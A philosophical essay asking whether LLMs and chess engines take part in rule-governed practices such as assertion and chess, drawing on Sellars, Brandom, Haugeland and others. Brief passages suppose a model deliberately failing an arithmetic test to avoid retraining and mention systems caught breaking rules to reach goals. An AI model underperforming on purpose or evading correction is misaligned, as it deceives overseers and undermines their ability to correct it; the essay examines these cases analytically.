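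Premise 3 of the argument from conformity to membership is that whatever has a record of conformity and pursues a goal of the practice follows the practice's rules. The bee is a problem for this premise, because its dance has an excellent record of conformity and serves the dance's goal, but the bee follows no rule. One could reply that the bee doesn't pursue the goal, since natural selection merely fitted the dance to it. But one could say the same of a system whose training fitted its output to a goal.

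When a child learns to talk, training takes the place of natural selection. Her parents encourage her to say "red" when something red is present and correct her when she says it otherwise, until she reliably gets it right. She says the word because it fits the pattern. Her parents, who do have the rule in mind, trained her to say it when it fits.

In *Language as Thought and as Communication* (1969), Sellars distinguishes rules about what someone ought to do, which apply to agents who can act on them, from rules about what ought to be. For example, the chimes of a clock ought to strike on the quarter hour. The clock has no duties and needn't grasp the rule, but a rule of this kind implies that somebody ought to bring the thing about, here whoever looks after the clock. Similarly, the rule that children ought to respond to red things with "red" implies that their parents ought to bring this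 about. Children start out as the ones such rules are about, and later act on the rules themselves when they correct others.

A trained LLM is at least pattern-governed. In the first stage of its training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to make the words that come next in human text more probable. If the model later puts a plural verb after a plural noun, it does so because this fits the pattern of English, much as the bee wiggles because of the dance. Nobody at this stage needs to have thought about verbs. The later stages are a little more like a childhood, since people write sample answers or rate the model's answers with guidelines in mind.

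The LLM therefore falls under rules for what ought to be. Its answers ought to be true, and its developers ought to make sure they are. It is harder to say whether the LLM *itself* ought to do anything. Its way of producing sentences doesn't settle the matter, because Sellars thinks much human talk is pattern-governed too. Children come under rules about what someone ought to do by becoming able to teach others. Developers already use LLMs to grade the answers of other LLMs, but this doesn't by itself show that LLMs have duties, since the master clock in a railway station corrects other clocks and has no duties. A teacher who lets a mistake pass, by contrast, is at fault, and the child's parents can ask her why she did it.

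### The parrot and the score

Robert Brandom, another American philosopher, developed Sellars's ideas in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He asks what distinguishes a person who reports that something is red from a parrot trained to squawk "That's red!" at red objects. The parrot may be just as reliable as the person, but it makes no claim because it doesn't understand that whatever is red is coloured, or that it isn't green. People who know how reliable the parrot is may then make the claim themselves. They don't need to know how they tell red things from others to make such a claim. Pete Wolfendale, a philosopher based in Newcastle upon Tyne, mentions another of Brandom's favourite examples in *Computation and its Connotations*, on his blog deontologistics. Workers who sort chicks by sex can be extremely reliable without being able to say how they do it, and they still make claims about the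 chicks.

An LLM trained only on text is nearly the parrot's opposite, since it can't pick out a red object but easily produces "coloured" and "not green". Wolfendale remarks that a blind biologist may get by without recognising a tiger on sight but must understand that tigers are animals. Such an LLM resembles the biologist more than the parrot, at least if understanding is only a matter of which sentences one produces after which others.

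For Brandom, a speaker who makes a claim takes on a *commitment*, which makes him answerable for the claim and for whatever follows from it. A speaker who says that a ball is red is also committed to its being coloured, even if he never thinks about colour in general. An *entitlement* is the right to make a claim. Speakers normally have it by default until someone challenges them with a good reason. Then they must give grounds or refer the challenger to the person they heard the claim from. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, as "red all over" rules out "green all over". A speaker who makes a claim also permits others to repeat it and to refer anyone who doubts it back to him.

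Brandom calls it scorekeeping when participants track these commitments and entitlements, their own and other people's. No score is official, and participants' scores can differ. If Tom says that the woman by the door is a surgeon, and Ruth knows that this woman is his landlady's sister, then on Ruth's score Tom is committed to the claim that his landlady's sister is a surgeon, even if he doesn't know who the woman is.

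Brandom denies that regular behaviour alone is enough for any of this. He calls the opposing view *regularism*, a term that Sambrotta (2026) applies to LLMs in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*. The pupil who wrote 1004 after 1000 illustrates the problem with regularism. Whatever he writes fits some regularity, so if following a rule were only behaving regularly, he couldn't go wrong.

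### One exchange, move by move

Suppose Nadia writes to a museum to ask whether she and her father can visit on Monday. In the first version of this case, a clerk types the replies.

With her question, Nadia asks the clerk to make a claim about opening hours but makes none herself. He answers that the museum opens every day except Tuesday. This commits him to its being open on Monday, although he hasn't mentioned Monday. Nadia has no reason to doubt him, so on her score he is entitled to the claim, and she tells her father that they can go. That makes it her claim as well. If her father asks how she knows, she can refer him to the clerk, who then has to defend it.

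Nadia's father says that he found the museum locked last Monday. This is a challenge to her claim, since it counts against the claim and he has good grounds for saying it. Nadia passes the challenge on to the clerk. He could dispute it, for example by saying that last Monday was a public holiday, but he would then have to answer for that claim too. Instead he checks, apologises, withdraws what he said and tells her that the museum closes on Mondays and Tuesdays. He is now committed to this new claim and has to give up whatever rested on the old one, such as a recommendation to book Monday's tour. Nadia withdraws what she told her father, and she will probably want more than the clerk's word next time.

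If a chatbot replaces the clerk, every sentence can stay the same, and so can Nadia's own moves, since she still made a claim to her father, met a challenge and withdrew the claim. But it is uncertain whether anyone else undertook or withdrew anything. Nadia could attribute the commitment to the chatbot. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because for Brandom, undertaking a commitment means doing something that gives others the right to attribute it to you, rather than performing a hidden mental act.

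A critic will say that the chatbot has done nothing of the kind. If the critic is right, the chatbot had no claim to withdraw, and Nadia wasn't relying on anyone's word when she told her father what she did. She may still have had good grounds for saying it, just as a usually reliable clock gives us good grounds for believing the time it shows. But she would then have been responsible for defending the claim from the start.

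### Norm conformance and norm participation

In *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, the computational linguist David Schlangen (2022) used this line of thought to criticize the language systems of the time. He imagines someone who looks past a friend and says "There is a tiger". An overhearer can infer that the speaker believes there is a tiger, and from that belief that there is one, or perhaps just a large tabby cat that looks like a small tiger.

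A captioning program can print "There is a tiger" when given a picture of one. If its captions usually match those that people gave, it has what Schlangen calls *norm conformance*. He describes several norms that connect what a human speaker sees to what they say. Someone who sees a tiger's shape ought to believe that there is a tiger. If they believe that, they ought also to believe that there is a mammal and a living thing. If they want to tell an English speaker what they believe, they ought to say "There is a tiger".

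The speaker can give any of these as a reason, and others can dispute it. A friend may say that the animal is a leopard, because tigers have stripes and leopards have spots, or may reject the norm itself by asking "Says who?" Schlangen uses *norm participation* for treating norms as reasons that speakers can offer, ask for and challenge.

He finds evidence of it in what researchers who study conversation call repair, speakers' efforts to fix problems of hearing, understanding or wording. In one study he cites, about half of the attempts to communicate by children between 12 and 18 months led to repair. Another, which compared conversations in several languages, found that speakers attempted repair about once every 1.4 minutes. Repair usually goes unnoticed, but a dispute over a word can reach a court. In 1893, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were fruit or vegetables for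 tax purposes, and it ruled that they were vegetables, although botanists class them as fruit.

One could object that a sufficiently accurate system would have nothing to repair, so conformance would be indistinguishable from participation. Schlangen answers that this assumes a single correct set of norms, which one could in principle find in the data. Few areas of life have such a set. For example, two gardeners may agree about every property of a plant but disagree about whether it is a weed, and no collection of labelled pictures will show who is right.

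This is a good answer to someone who wants more accurate captions, but a weaker one to someone who wants more accurate *repair*. Speakers also have norms for disputing a word, conceding a point and asking what someone meant, and written conversations are full of examples. A system could learn to conform to these norms too, and then it would argue about weeds much as gardeners do. Schlangen can't easily rule this out, because he says that orientation towards a standard shows in the ability to appeal to it when challenged. He even suggests that a system that kept a coherent set of norms, used them to explain itself and reacted to corrections would go some way towards more meaningful language use.

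### What has changed since 2022

Schlangen began with a test of GPT-3, which described the colour green as refreshing and vibrant. When he held two objects up to the screen and asked which was green, it repeated the description. He called the test profoundly unfair, since the model received only text. Many current chatbots accept images and would answer correctly.

Schlangen's main claim, that the systems were capable only of norm conformance, is also dated. He based it on the observation that developers optimised them for accuracy and did not build them to engage in repair. Today's chatbots ask what a user meant, give reasons for an answer, withdraw it when the user finds a mistake, and sometimes defend it when the user is wrong. They now meet much of his own behavioural criterion. He also complained that models used for answering questions cut the link between an answer and its source,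 which a search engine preserves. Chatbots that search the web and link to pages have partly restored it, though the linked page may not support the answer.

His views on responsibility have held up better. He argued that an organisation that deploys such a system has to take over the system's "commitments", because the system cannot suffer the consequences of being wrong. He also thought that a user who disagreed with the system would have nobody to address. A user can now argue with a chatbot, but winning the argument doesn't normally change what the chatbot tells the next user.

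The objection to the second view is that LLMs now meet its requirements for participation, since they give reasons, accept corrections and dispute claims. Sambrotta grants much of this but denies that they take part. His commentary supports and extends the article *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*. (The "space of reasons" is Sellars's phrase for the setting in which people justify what they say.) According to Sambrotta, the article accepts that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted, but concludes that they only simulate assertion because they undertake no commitments.

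The article relies mainly on comparing how children and LLMs learn. A child's teachers treat her as having made a claim and as answerable for it. An LLM's training, even with human feedback, is supposed to leave it only with statistical norms about which words go together. But this comparison is evidence about where the LLM's abilities came from. One could also describe a child's early training as encouragement and repetition, without mentioning reasons, but that wouldn't show that she never comes to have any.

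The difference in how the teachers treat their pupils is more promising, but users also treat a chatbot as having made a claim when they point out that its answer contradicts the previous one and demand a correction. Sambrotta could reply that this treatment is appropriate for a child, who will one day answer for herself, but not for a chatbot. That may be true, but he would then need a reason that doesn't come from the statistics of words. If the community decides who takes part, as the fifth view holds, there may be no such reason.

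Another way to look for missing commitments is to challenge what a model has said. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, treats an LLM's initial stance on a question as a bundle of commitments and tests it in two ways. The first forces the discussion into morally loaded vocabulary, and the second stipulates an empirical finding that conflicts with one of the model's optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its position, but in Muhammad's judgment it did not "cleanly own withdrawals". Muhammad concludes that LLM explanations are tools within our space of reasons and not yet unambiguous participants in it. Many politicians would also fail this test, and a case study like this is weak evidence, whatever larger experiments on how models respond to challenge may find.

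### Who owes the apology

Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that if a chatbot can't answer for what it says, often nobody does. A responsibility gap is a situation in which we would normally look for someone to hold responsible, but no candidate fits. Philosophers have mostly discussed such gaps in the cases of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, where the harm may concern society at large. Löhr thinks chatbots create a more personal kind. Someone who makes a promise owes it to a particular person, and normally only that person may complain if it isn't kept. The same goes for telling someone that the bank opens on Sundays.

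Several philosophers fill the gap by treating a chatbot as a proxy through which its engineers or their company speak. Löhr accepts this for simple cases. If someone orders chocolate from Amazon through its voice assistant, Alexa, and receives socks, Amazon owes them an apology. He rejects the proxy view for an imagined successor, "Alexa 2.0", which Amazon sells as a learning system, with a manual warning that it may need a year to adapt to its owner.

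Suppose the owner tells this device to turn on the oven at exactly six o'clock and comes home to cold food. Amazon would have to answer for selling a defective device, but its technicians find no defect, because making mistakes is part of how the device learns. The engineers couldn't have predicted or controlled this particular mistake. Löhr infers that neither the company nor its engineers are the right target for the owner's complaint. He concludes that we must either broaden our notion of responsibility so that some chatbots can bear it, which he prefers, or accept that chatbots don't speak, which would leave us with no language to describe what they do.

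Much of this gap comes from the manual. The company could sell the same device with a promise to take responsibility for everything it says and does, and the owner could then complain to the company about dinner. Löhr would answer that this meets only the legal, impersonal obligation, and that a personal one remains, just as a careless clerk owes an apology in addition to the museum's. But the clerk owes that apology because he was careless. If the company has paid and no person was careless, it isn't clear that any obligation remains.

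The other side of the dilemma is also less uncomfortable than Löhr suggests, since there are several ways to describe sentences that nobody asserts. Wolfendale treats the parrot's squawks as options for moves, which people can take up as claims of their own. Sambrotta speaks of "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although nobody undertakes the commitments. He adds that users may be joining in a kind of make-believe in which the chatbot asserts things. He rejects the proxy account too, because in a typical conversation with an LLM he finds no identifiable party who stands behind the content. (For a museum that runs its own chatbot, this seems too quick.)

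Under all these descriptions, the person who repeats a chatbot's answer is responsible for defending it. Nadia may not know that she has taken on this responsibility, because the answer reads like one from a person who would defend it for her.

### In the game without playing it

Belshaw's *LLMs are “in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it”* quotes and summarises a post in which Wolfendale places LLMs between players and bystanders. Wolfendale agrees that current systems have no beliefs, no intentions and no stable view of the world. But he compares their outputs to rumours, which come from many people and have no single author. We can still ask what a rumour means, doubt it and try to trace it. He points out that most people can talk meaningfully about black holes only because they trust experts, so a lack of first-hand experience can't disqualify LLMs. In his view, we differ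 from LLMs in that others can ask us for our reasons, and our views may change as a result.

The comparison with a rumour fits the question of authorship better than it fits conversation. Nobody can ask a rumour that the bakery is closing whether it means this year or next, but an LLM will produce an answer. In his post on deontologistics, Wolfendale partly allows for this difference by calling what LLMs have learned *proto-cognitive*. They have learned both inferences, such as that if today is Tuesday then tomorrow is Wednesday, and mere associations, such as those that separate "queer" from "strange", without distinguishing the two. He speculates that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, partly filter the inferences from the associations. If he is right, LLMs can get closer by degrees to playing. But even if an LLM made better inferences, Nadia still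 would not know whom to hold to the museum's opening hours.

In an essay for Aeon, he connects being a person with moral responsibility, and so with being accountable to others. A chess program that sacrifices its queen to tempt an opponent into checkmate may be reasoning about means, but people also reason about which goals to have and revise them. According to (Roughly) Daily, he concludes that current AI systems show glimmers of wisdom and creativity but entirely lack autonomy, the capacity to question and revise one's own motivations. This weakens the support that premise 3 drew from the system's goal. Aiming at checkmate may explain why a program keeps to the rules in new positions, but the program can't question whether checkmate is worth aiming at, so it can't justify that goal to others.

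Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, derives a similar condition from the work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. According to Habermas, people who try to reach an understanding claim that what they say is true, morally or socially right, and sincere, and each expects the others to be able to contest these claims. Monti grants that chatbots correct mistakes when users point them out, but he argues that they cannot question the guidelines under which they operate. If the developer bans certain words, the chatbot can't use them, contest the ban or revise it. He is also not satisfied by explanations that only imitate the usual form of an explanation. He would prefer a chatbot that could show which of its training sources bore on a statement, though he thinks even this would fall short of a dialogue between equals.

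The example of the ban proves less than Monti needs. Current LLMs can write a well-argued objection to a developer's guideline, so they can contest it, at least in their behaviour. They can't change the guideline, but a newsreader can't change the broadcaster's rules either, and she still takes part in conversation. She can, however, say the forbidden word on air and defend herself afterwards, or resign. If an LLM produces a forbidden word, its developer will look for a fault in the training and won't ask it to justify itself.

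Brandom's account offers another way for an LLM to count as a participant, because the sanctions that enforce a community's norms need not hurt. In one of his examples, people may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from a certain tree. The community might beat those who enter without one, or it might only take away their right to attend a festival. Similarly, a speaker who keeps making false claims loses the right to have others rely on what they say, and users can stop relying on a chatbot as easily as on a person.

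But people can also stop relying on a thermometer, and nobody would call that holding the thermometer to account. In a passage Löhr quotes, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn suggest a possible difference. If the sanction for a false assertion is a loss of credibility, then others must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be *bad* for the speaker. They argue that the chatbots they consider fail the last condition because these systems have no interests, so nothing can be good or bad for them.

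## The view that a participant must have something at stake

Butlin and Viebahn were writing only about assertion. Some philosophers think more generally that a participant in any practice must have something at stake. Chess is a good test of this view because a player can complete a game without making a claim or giving a reason.

We ordinarily say that chess programs play chess, and Go associations have given honorary ranks to a Go program. On the third view, these programs don't literally play. A chess program produces the moves of a very strong player, but winning and losing make no difference to it, so it isn't trying to do anything that could count as playing.

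### How an engine chooses a move

An engine gives each position a score, usually measured in pawns. In older engines, programmers wrote the scoring formula by hand, with a knight worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Newer ones mostly rely on a neural network. The engine searches through possible continuations, assuming the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the engine.

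Suppose that White has two legal moves, A and B, and that Black has two replies to each. After A, the replies lead to positions with scores of +3 and −1 for White. After B, they lead to +1 and +0.5. The engine calculates as follows:

value of A = min(+3, −1) = −1

value of B = min(+1, +0.5) = +0.5

best value = max(−1, +0.5) = +0.5

So it plays B, although A could have led to the best of the four positions. A real engine looks many moves further ahead, skips lines that can't change the result, and gives checkmate a higher score than any other position.

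If the engine has a goal, it is to reach the highest score. The rules of chess are in a separate part of the program, which lists the legal moves in each position, and the search considers only moves on that list. This weakens the case for premise 3, which relied on the idea that aiming at checkmate explains why a system keeps to the rules in new positions. An engine's aim explains why its moves are good, but they are legal because they come from the list. If a programmer let knights move three squares straight ahead, the engine would make that move whenever it scored best. If the programmer reversed the sign of the score, the engine would search just as thoroughly for ways to lose.

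A long record of legal wins therefore shows that the list is correct and the search effective, but not that the engine has any attitude to the rules or the result.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected such doubts. In *Higher Games*, published in MIT Technology Review in 2007, ten years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, he asks people who deny that machines really play chess what real play would be. He argues that Kasparov's brain must also search, with very good ways of leaving out unpromising lines, and that nobody knows how it does so, not even Kasparov. He adds that Deep Blue's designers had done much of its analysis in advance, just as Kasparov had learned much of his from other players, coaches and books.

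This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a player must find moves in the human way, but the third view is about whether the moves matter to the player. Dennett mentions one such difference: the computers of 2007 couldn't be bored, embarrassed or anxious about losing other players' respect, so they didn't know when to accept a draw. He describes offering a draw or resigning as the one decision that opens the sealed world of chess to the real one, where life is short and other things matter more. A programmer can imitate this decision with an arbitrary rule, such as resigning once the engine's score has stayed below −10 for five moves. Dennett treats this as a small exception. A defender of the third view would give it much more weight, because chess stays sealed off from the rest of life only as long as players who have other things to do keep it that way.

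Anyone who denies that Deep Blue played chess also has to say whom Kasparov lost to. Chess takes two players, so either he was playing IBM's engineers, who could not have beaten him by themselves, or he wasn't playing chess either. The engine also differs from the wall that a tennis player practises against, because a wall doesn't aim for the corner the player has left open. *Preferential Engagement and What Can We Learn from Online Chess?* suggests a less awkward description, in which a chess game between two humans consists of two intertwined but independent games, and only one remains when a computer replaces one of the humans. If the two are independent, the remaining one may well be chess, but that doesn't settle whether the engine plays it or only the human does.

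### Accepting rules in order to play

The philosopher Bernard Suits proposed a definition of playing a game in *The Grasshopper* (1978), which The Marginalian (2026) quotes. It has four parts:

- The goal is a state of affairs that the player tries to bring about, such as a golf ball's being in a hole.
- The player uses only the means that the rules permit.
- The rules rule out more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. A golfer may not carry the ball to the hole.
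- The player accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible. Suits calls this the *lusory attitude*, from the Latin word for playing.

In chess, the goal is presumably a position in which one king can't escape attack. Anyone can set up such a position by hand in a few seconds, far more efficiently than by playing for it. This part of the definition, the goal, fits chess less well than golf, since the position is hard to describe without mentioning the rules. *Chess is Not a Game* (Vossen 2008) uses Suits's own notions to argue for the claim in its title. If Vossen is right, neither human players nor the engine meet the definition. But the fourth part of Suits's definition may still point to something that human players have and engines lack.

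A human chess player who follows the rules gives up chances to cheat, such as moving a piece while the opponent is away from the board. A chess engine gives up nothing by keeping to legal moves, because its search contains no others. The rules limit the engine as walls limit a rat in a maze, without its accepting them for the sake of the game. The programmers do have the lusory attitude, since they wrote the list of legal moves because without it there would be no chess for the engine to win.

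It isn't clear, though, that every player needs this attitude. Suppose a prison guard makes two prisoners play chess for an extra blanket. They keep to the rules because they are cold and afraid of the guard, but they are still playing chess. One way to repair the definition is to require only that *someone* put the rules in force to make the game possible. The guard does this for the prisoners, but programmers and tournament organisers also do it for the engine. The repaired definition therefore seems to count the engine as a player too, which is a problem for the third view.

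Suits's definition does not help with conversation either. Nobody accepted the rules of English in order to make talking possible, and most of us were talking before we were able to accept any rules.

### Playing for sweets

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives an example in *After Virtue* (1981) that extends more easily to other practices. He imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn it but badly wants sweets. He promises the child sweets for playing with him once a week, and more for winning, and he plays so that winning is difficult but possible. The child plays to win. But as long as the sweets are the only reason for playing, the child has every reason to cheat when it would work, and no reason not to.

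MacIntyre hopes that the child will in time discover the goods *internal* to the practice of chess, such as a particular kind of analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity. We can describe these goods only in terms of chess or games like it, and only people with experience of such games can recognise them. Sweets, money and fame are *external* goods, which people can get in many other ways. A child who plays for the internal goods defeats only himself if he cheats.

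The example shows that wanting to win doesn't make a player loyal to the rules, and that this loyalty has to come from something else. It doesn't show that someone who plays for external goods isn't playing, since MacIntyre says that the child plays from the start.

An engine seems to fit neither of his descriptions. It doesn't want sweets, and it doesn't enjoy strategic imagination, though human players who study its games may enjoy more of it than any earlier generation did. Training *rewards* a program for winning only in Turing's sense, through a signal that changes the program's parameters. Once training ends, the engine gets nothing for winning, so it has neither the child's reason to cheat nor the older child's reason not to. MacIntyre's worry applies better to systems that were rewarded only for results in training and can choose among a wider range of actions. Researchers have caught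 some of these systems breaking rules to reach a goal.

### Insisting on the rules

John Haugeland, another American philosopher, tried to explain what loyalty to the rules involves. He is well known for his remark in a 1979 essay that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". The essay is about understanding stories, but its minimal conditions for saying that an unfamiliar system plays chess are surprisingly lenient, and any chess engine meets them. Lemelin (2025) sets them out in *Haugeland’s understanding*. We must have a systematic way of identifying the system's inputs and outputs, and a reliable way of translating them into chess moves. A sceptic then plays against the system to see whether its moves make sense.

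Haugeland later asked for more. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes his distinction between two kinds of skill. *Mundane* skills enable a player to recognise the pieces, move them and deal with the opponent. *Constitutive* skills enable a player to tell whether what happens on the board accords with the standards of chess. His reasons for thinking that players need the constitutive ones, and a commitment to go with them, are roughly these:

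1. A piece of wood is a rook only because it has a rook's place in a game with certain rules.
2. Those rules can make it a rook only if a breach of them is possible and players can recognise one.
3. Recognising a breach isn't enough. If everyone shrugged when rooks moved diagonally, there would soon be no rooks, only pieces of wood that people pushed about. Players have to insist on the rules.
4. Sometimes insisting fails, because the players cannot restore the position or because the rules no longer give them a game worth playing. They must then be ready to revise the rules or give the game up.

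Bobby Fischer, world champion from 1972 to 1975, did something like this when he decided that chess had lost its rational purity. Dennett recounts that Fischer proposed placing the major pieces at random in the back row at the start of each game, with the two sides mirroring each other, which makes nearly all memorised openings useless. Programmers have since adapted engines to the new game, though no engine had identified a flaw in the old one.

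In a sense, chess programs enforce the rules more strictly than people do. If a user drags a bishop along a file in a chess app, the bishop returns to its square. But the app would also reject a legal move that a programmer had mistakenly left off its list of legal moves, because it can check moves against the list but can't check whether the list is correct.

In an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), Haugeland makes a similar point about science. Scientists must give a damn when a theory conflicts with an observation, and must work to remove the conflict. If they can't, they must face the possibility of giving up the whole theory. He thinks machines can't do anything like this, because people can choose whether to follow the rules they are given, whereas a computer can't refuse to run whatever program has the highest priority,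 so long as the code is well formed. He calls it "absurd, and even vile" to suppose that a person who refuses out of love or conscience is only following a higher-priority rule.

The contrast looks weaker now than it did in 2006. An LLM can refuse its user's instructions even though its processor carries out every line of code, just as a person can refuse even though their nerve cells don't. In Turing's terms, Haugeland was comparing human beings at the level of rules of conduct with computers at the level of laws of behaviour. He could reply that the developers trained the LLM to refuse, and that he meant something more demanding, which he describes as standing up and deciding who one is.

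Lemelin defends this more demanding condition. He grants that LLMs now do most of what Haugeland's essay required of a reader. For example, ChatGPT works out that "it" refers to the raincoat in "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet". But he thinks such a system doesn't care about who it is. A biologist who watches cells divide has to get the details right partly because her work, her hopes and her self-respect depend on it. Lemelin denies that care is a component engineers could add to the others, because he thinks it transforms what all the other abilities are.

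His concession makes the view difficult to test. If a system that doesn't care can match a careful reader sentence for sentence, then we can't detect care from the sentences, and we need some other reason to think that the reader cares and the system doesn't.

### Watches and bacteria

Gubelmann offers such a reason. Current LLMs probably pass his earlier test for understanding a language, but in 2024 he argued that they are not speakers:

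1. A speaker must be able to perform speech acts, such as informing, threatening or baptising.
2. Speech acts are actions, and actions require intentions.
3. LLMs have no intentions.
4. So LLMs are not speakers.

The two positions are compatible, since knowing a language is different from saying something in it. Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Gubelmann suggests asking whether it makes sense to distinguish between a system malfunctioning and it doing the wrong thing on purpose. A police officer may misread a number plate or deliberately write down the wrong number. If ChatGPT gives hopeless advice on hunting deer, we don't seriously wonder whether it is trying to protect the deer.

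The same test works for chess. A father who lets his daughter win blunders on purpose. An engine set to its lowest level also blunders and loses to her, but it is working as its makers intended. If it blunders like that at its highest level, it has a bug, so we never have reason to say that it threw the game.

Such a case is easier to imagine for an LLM. Suppose a model reads that its developers will retrain it if it scores high on an arithmetic test, and it then gets sums wrong that it always gets right elsewhere. It seems wrong to call this a malfunction. But Gubelmann would say that the model acts on purpose only if the goal comes from its own goal-setting, not from another layer of mechanism that people have added. So asking whether the model fails on purpose doesn't settle whether it has goals of its own, because we have to know that before we can answer.

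Gubelmann's answer draws on Immanuel Kant's distinction between mechanisms and organisms. A watchmaker decides what a watch is for, and someone who knew its construction could calculate its exact state on a day in 2199. An organism keeps itself going. Even a bacterium maintains its membrane, takes in energy and repairs itself, and it dies when it stops. Nobody imposed the goal of survival on it, and it can't drop that goal and remain an organism. Gubelmann therefore counts survival as the bacterium's own goal, and he finds nothing comparable in an LLM.

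Gubelmann doesn't think LLMs are quite like watches, however. When engineers trained the transformer, the kind of network LLMs are based on, parts of it came to specialise in tasks such as working out what a pronoun refers to, though nobody had assigned them those tasks. LLMs also adapt quickly to new tasks. Gubelmann concludes that they have *cognitive autonomy*, the power to find their own ways of reaching a goal. They lack *material autonomy*, the power to maintain themselves, and *moral autonomy*, the power to reflect on whether a goal is worth pursuing or permissible. Kant thought that nothing could have cognitive autonomy without the other two. Gubelmann admits that if LLMs do have it without the others, it becomes harder to insist that moral autonomy needs a living body. But he suggests that a machine with goals of its own would no longer be artificial, so "artificial speaker" may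 be a contradiction in terms, which comes close to settling the question by definition.

The bacterium's goal also differs from a chess player's, because a person can give up chess without ceasing to be what they are. People adopt the goal of winning, as they adopt the goals of most conversations, so Gubelmann must also claim that only a thing with a built-in goal like survival can adopt any other. One of his own examples makes this look doubtful. He imagines a racist who wants food from a Chinese restaurant and dictates an order full of slurs and grammatical mistakes. Her AI assistant corrects the grammar, replaces the slurs, translates the order into Chinese and phones the restaurant. Gubelmann says that the assistant intends nothing by this, since it isn't hungry and has no wish to protect the staff. But a human interpreter paid to do the same job might not be hungry or care about the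 staff either, and the interpreter would certainly be speaking.

### Bodies that run down

Enactive cognitive science, which treats thinking and talking as activities of living bodies, offers a way to connect adopted goals with survival. In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) describe a body as a network of processes that are always running down and can continue only if the body acts on the world. Each action relieves one tension and introduces another, as when someone uses up energy looking for food. They call this condition *precariousness*. They also find it in skilled movement and social interaction, and all three levels affect one another. For example, hunger shapes how a society organises its day, and its mealtimes affect when people are hungry.

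Talking follows the same pattern. People doing something together can fail to coordinate, and they manage this risk by speaking, which usually creates a new tension elsewhere. A candidate at a job interview is coordinating with strangers before anyone asks a question, and her answers have to suit the question, the tone and the occasion at once. Birhane and McGann conclude that LLMs are not linguistic agents as humans are, because they lack embodiment, participation and precariousness. Their main illustration is *algospeak*, the substitute words, such as "unalive" for "kill", that people invent on platforms where software removes certain terms. Users who coin these words can lose their accounts if they misjudge them.

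This account fits small children better than the requirement that a participant answer for its moves. A two-year-old who points at a cookie can't defend a claim, but she plainly has something at stake. Birhane and McGann hold that the simplest linguistic activity is more like our exchanges with babies who can't yet talk, or even with pets, than like producing grammatical sentences.

They also argue that large claims about LLMs assume that a language is complete and that data can capture all of it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, objects that he knows of nobody who would argue for either assumption. He seems right that admirers of LLMs needn't do so, since no human's English is complete. But the argument from precariousness doesn't depend on the charge about completeness.

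The argument seems to prove too little when applied to chess. A chess engine isn't depleted when it loses. But a retired man who plays an anonymous opponent online after supper may have forgotten the result by bedtime. He is precarious in the sense that all living things are, but that has very little to do with whether he moves his knight or his bishop.

### Players who don't care

Many people take part in practices without caring about them. A professional who grew sick of chess years ago may still play in tournaments to pay his rent. Conscripts may march in a parade they think is ridiculous. If such people take part, it is not obvious why not caring should exclude a chess engine.

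The answer depends on what must be at stake. If a participant must care about the internal goods of the practice, the professional and MacIntyre's child are both counterexamples. Haugeland's condition holds up better, because someone can insist on the rules without enjoying the game. A bored professional will still stop the clock and call the arbiter if his opponent moves a bishop along a file. The conscript is a harder case, since he may not care how anyone marches once the sergeant looks away. Haugeland could say, as Hart said of legal systems, that a practice can survive when some people merely conform to its rules. But then the conscript takes part without insisting on anything, and the engine's failure to insist is no longer a reason to deny that it takes part.

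A weaker version of the view requires only that the participant have something at stake. The professional needs his fee and the conscript fears punishment, whereas the engine needs and fears nothing. This gives the expected answer in each case, but only because human beings always have something at stake, even when asleep at the board. The stake must at least explain what the participant does. Fear explains why the conscript keeps in step, and the fee why the professional bothers to calculate. The engine's score explains its moves in the same way. Someone who thinks that fear is a stake and a score isn't will probably say that the conscript *feels* fear. That may be right, but it turns the third view into a claim about consciousness, which the arguments of Suits and MacIntyre do not support.

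LLM agents, programs in which an LLM uses tools such as a web browser to work towards a goal by itself, challenge the view more than chess engines do. An agent that repairs software may run a test, find that its repair has broken something else, undo it and try another approach, over hundreds of steps. This looks like what Haugeland called giving a damn about whether theory and observation agree. Persistence alone is weak evidence of a stake, since Pettit's air conditioner is persistent too. But the agent, unlike the air conditioner, can also report that its task makes no sense as described.

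### Whether training can give a system its own goals

Gubelmann denies that the agent's goals are its own, partly because they came from its developers and users. But an outside origin isn't enough to show this. The bacterium didn't choose its goal either. Parents may choose chess for their daughter and bribe her with sweets to learn it, and by sixteen her love of the game is entirely her own.

If MacIntyre is right, the girl meanwhile acquires reasons for playing well that have nothing to do with sweets. She can also weigh chess against other things she cares about, and at eighteen she may decide it isn't worth her weekends.

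AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, went through part of this process. It started with the rules of chess and random play, then played millions of games against itself while training adjusted its network based on the results. After training, it still chooses strong moves without any further reward, so in one respect it is like a player who no longer needs the sweets. But winning is its own goal only in the sense that telling the time is a watch's goal. It has nothing to weigh against winning, so it can't decide that a game isn't worth the trouble.

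Suppose a company tried to give its engines a stake by deleting any that lost ten games in a row. An engine's search would run exactly as before, because deletion wouldn't affect the score. If the programmers included deletion in the score, the engine would avoid it just as it avoids losing a rook. Birhane and McGann could reply that this is a penalty imposed from outside, whereas a living body has to keep remaking itself to exist. A more optimistic article in Epoché Magazine (2023) draws on Haugeland and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger to argue that, with enough time, we might make computers give a damn by strengthening their capacity to heed finitude, time and a complex world. But if Lemelin is right that care isn't a component, adding a deadline or a limited lifespan to an existing design won't be enough.

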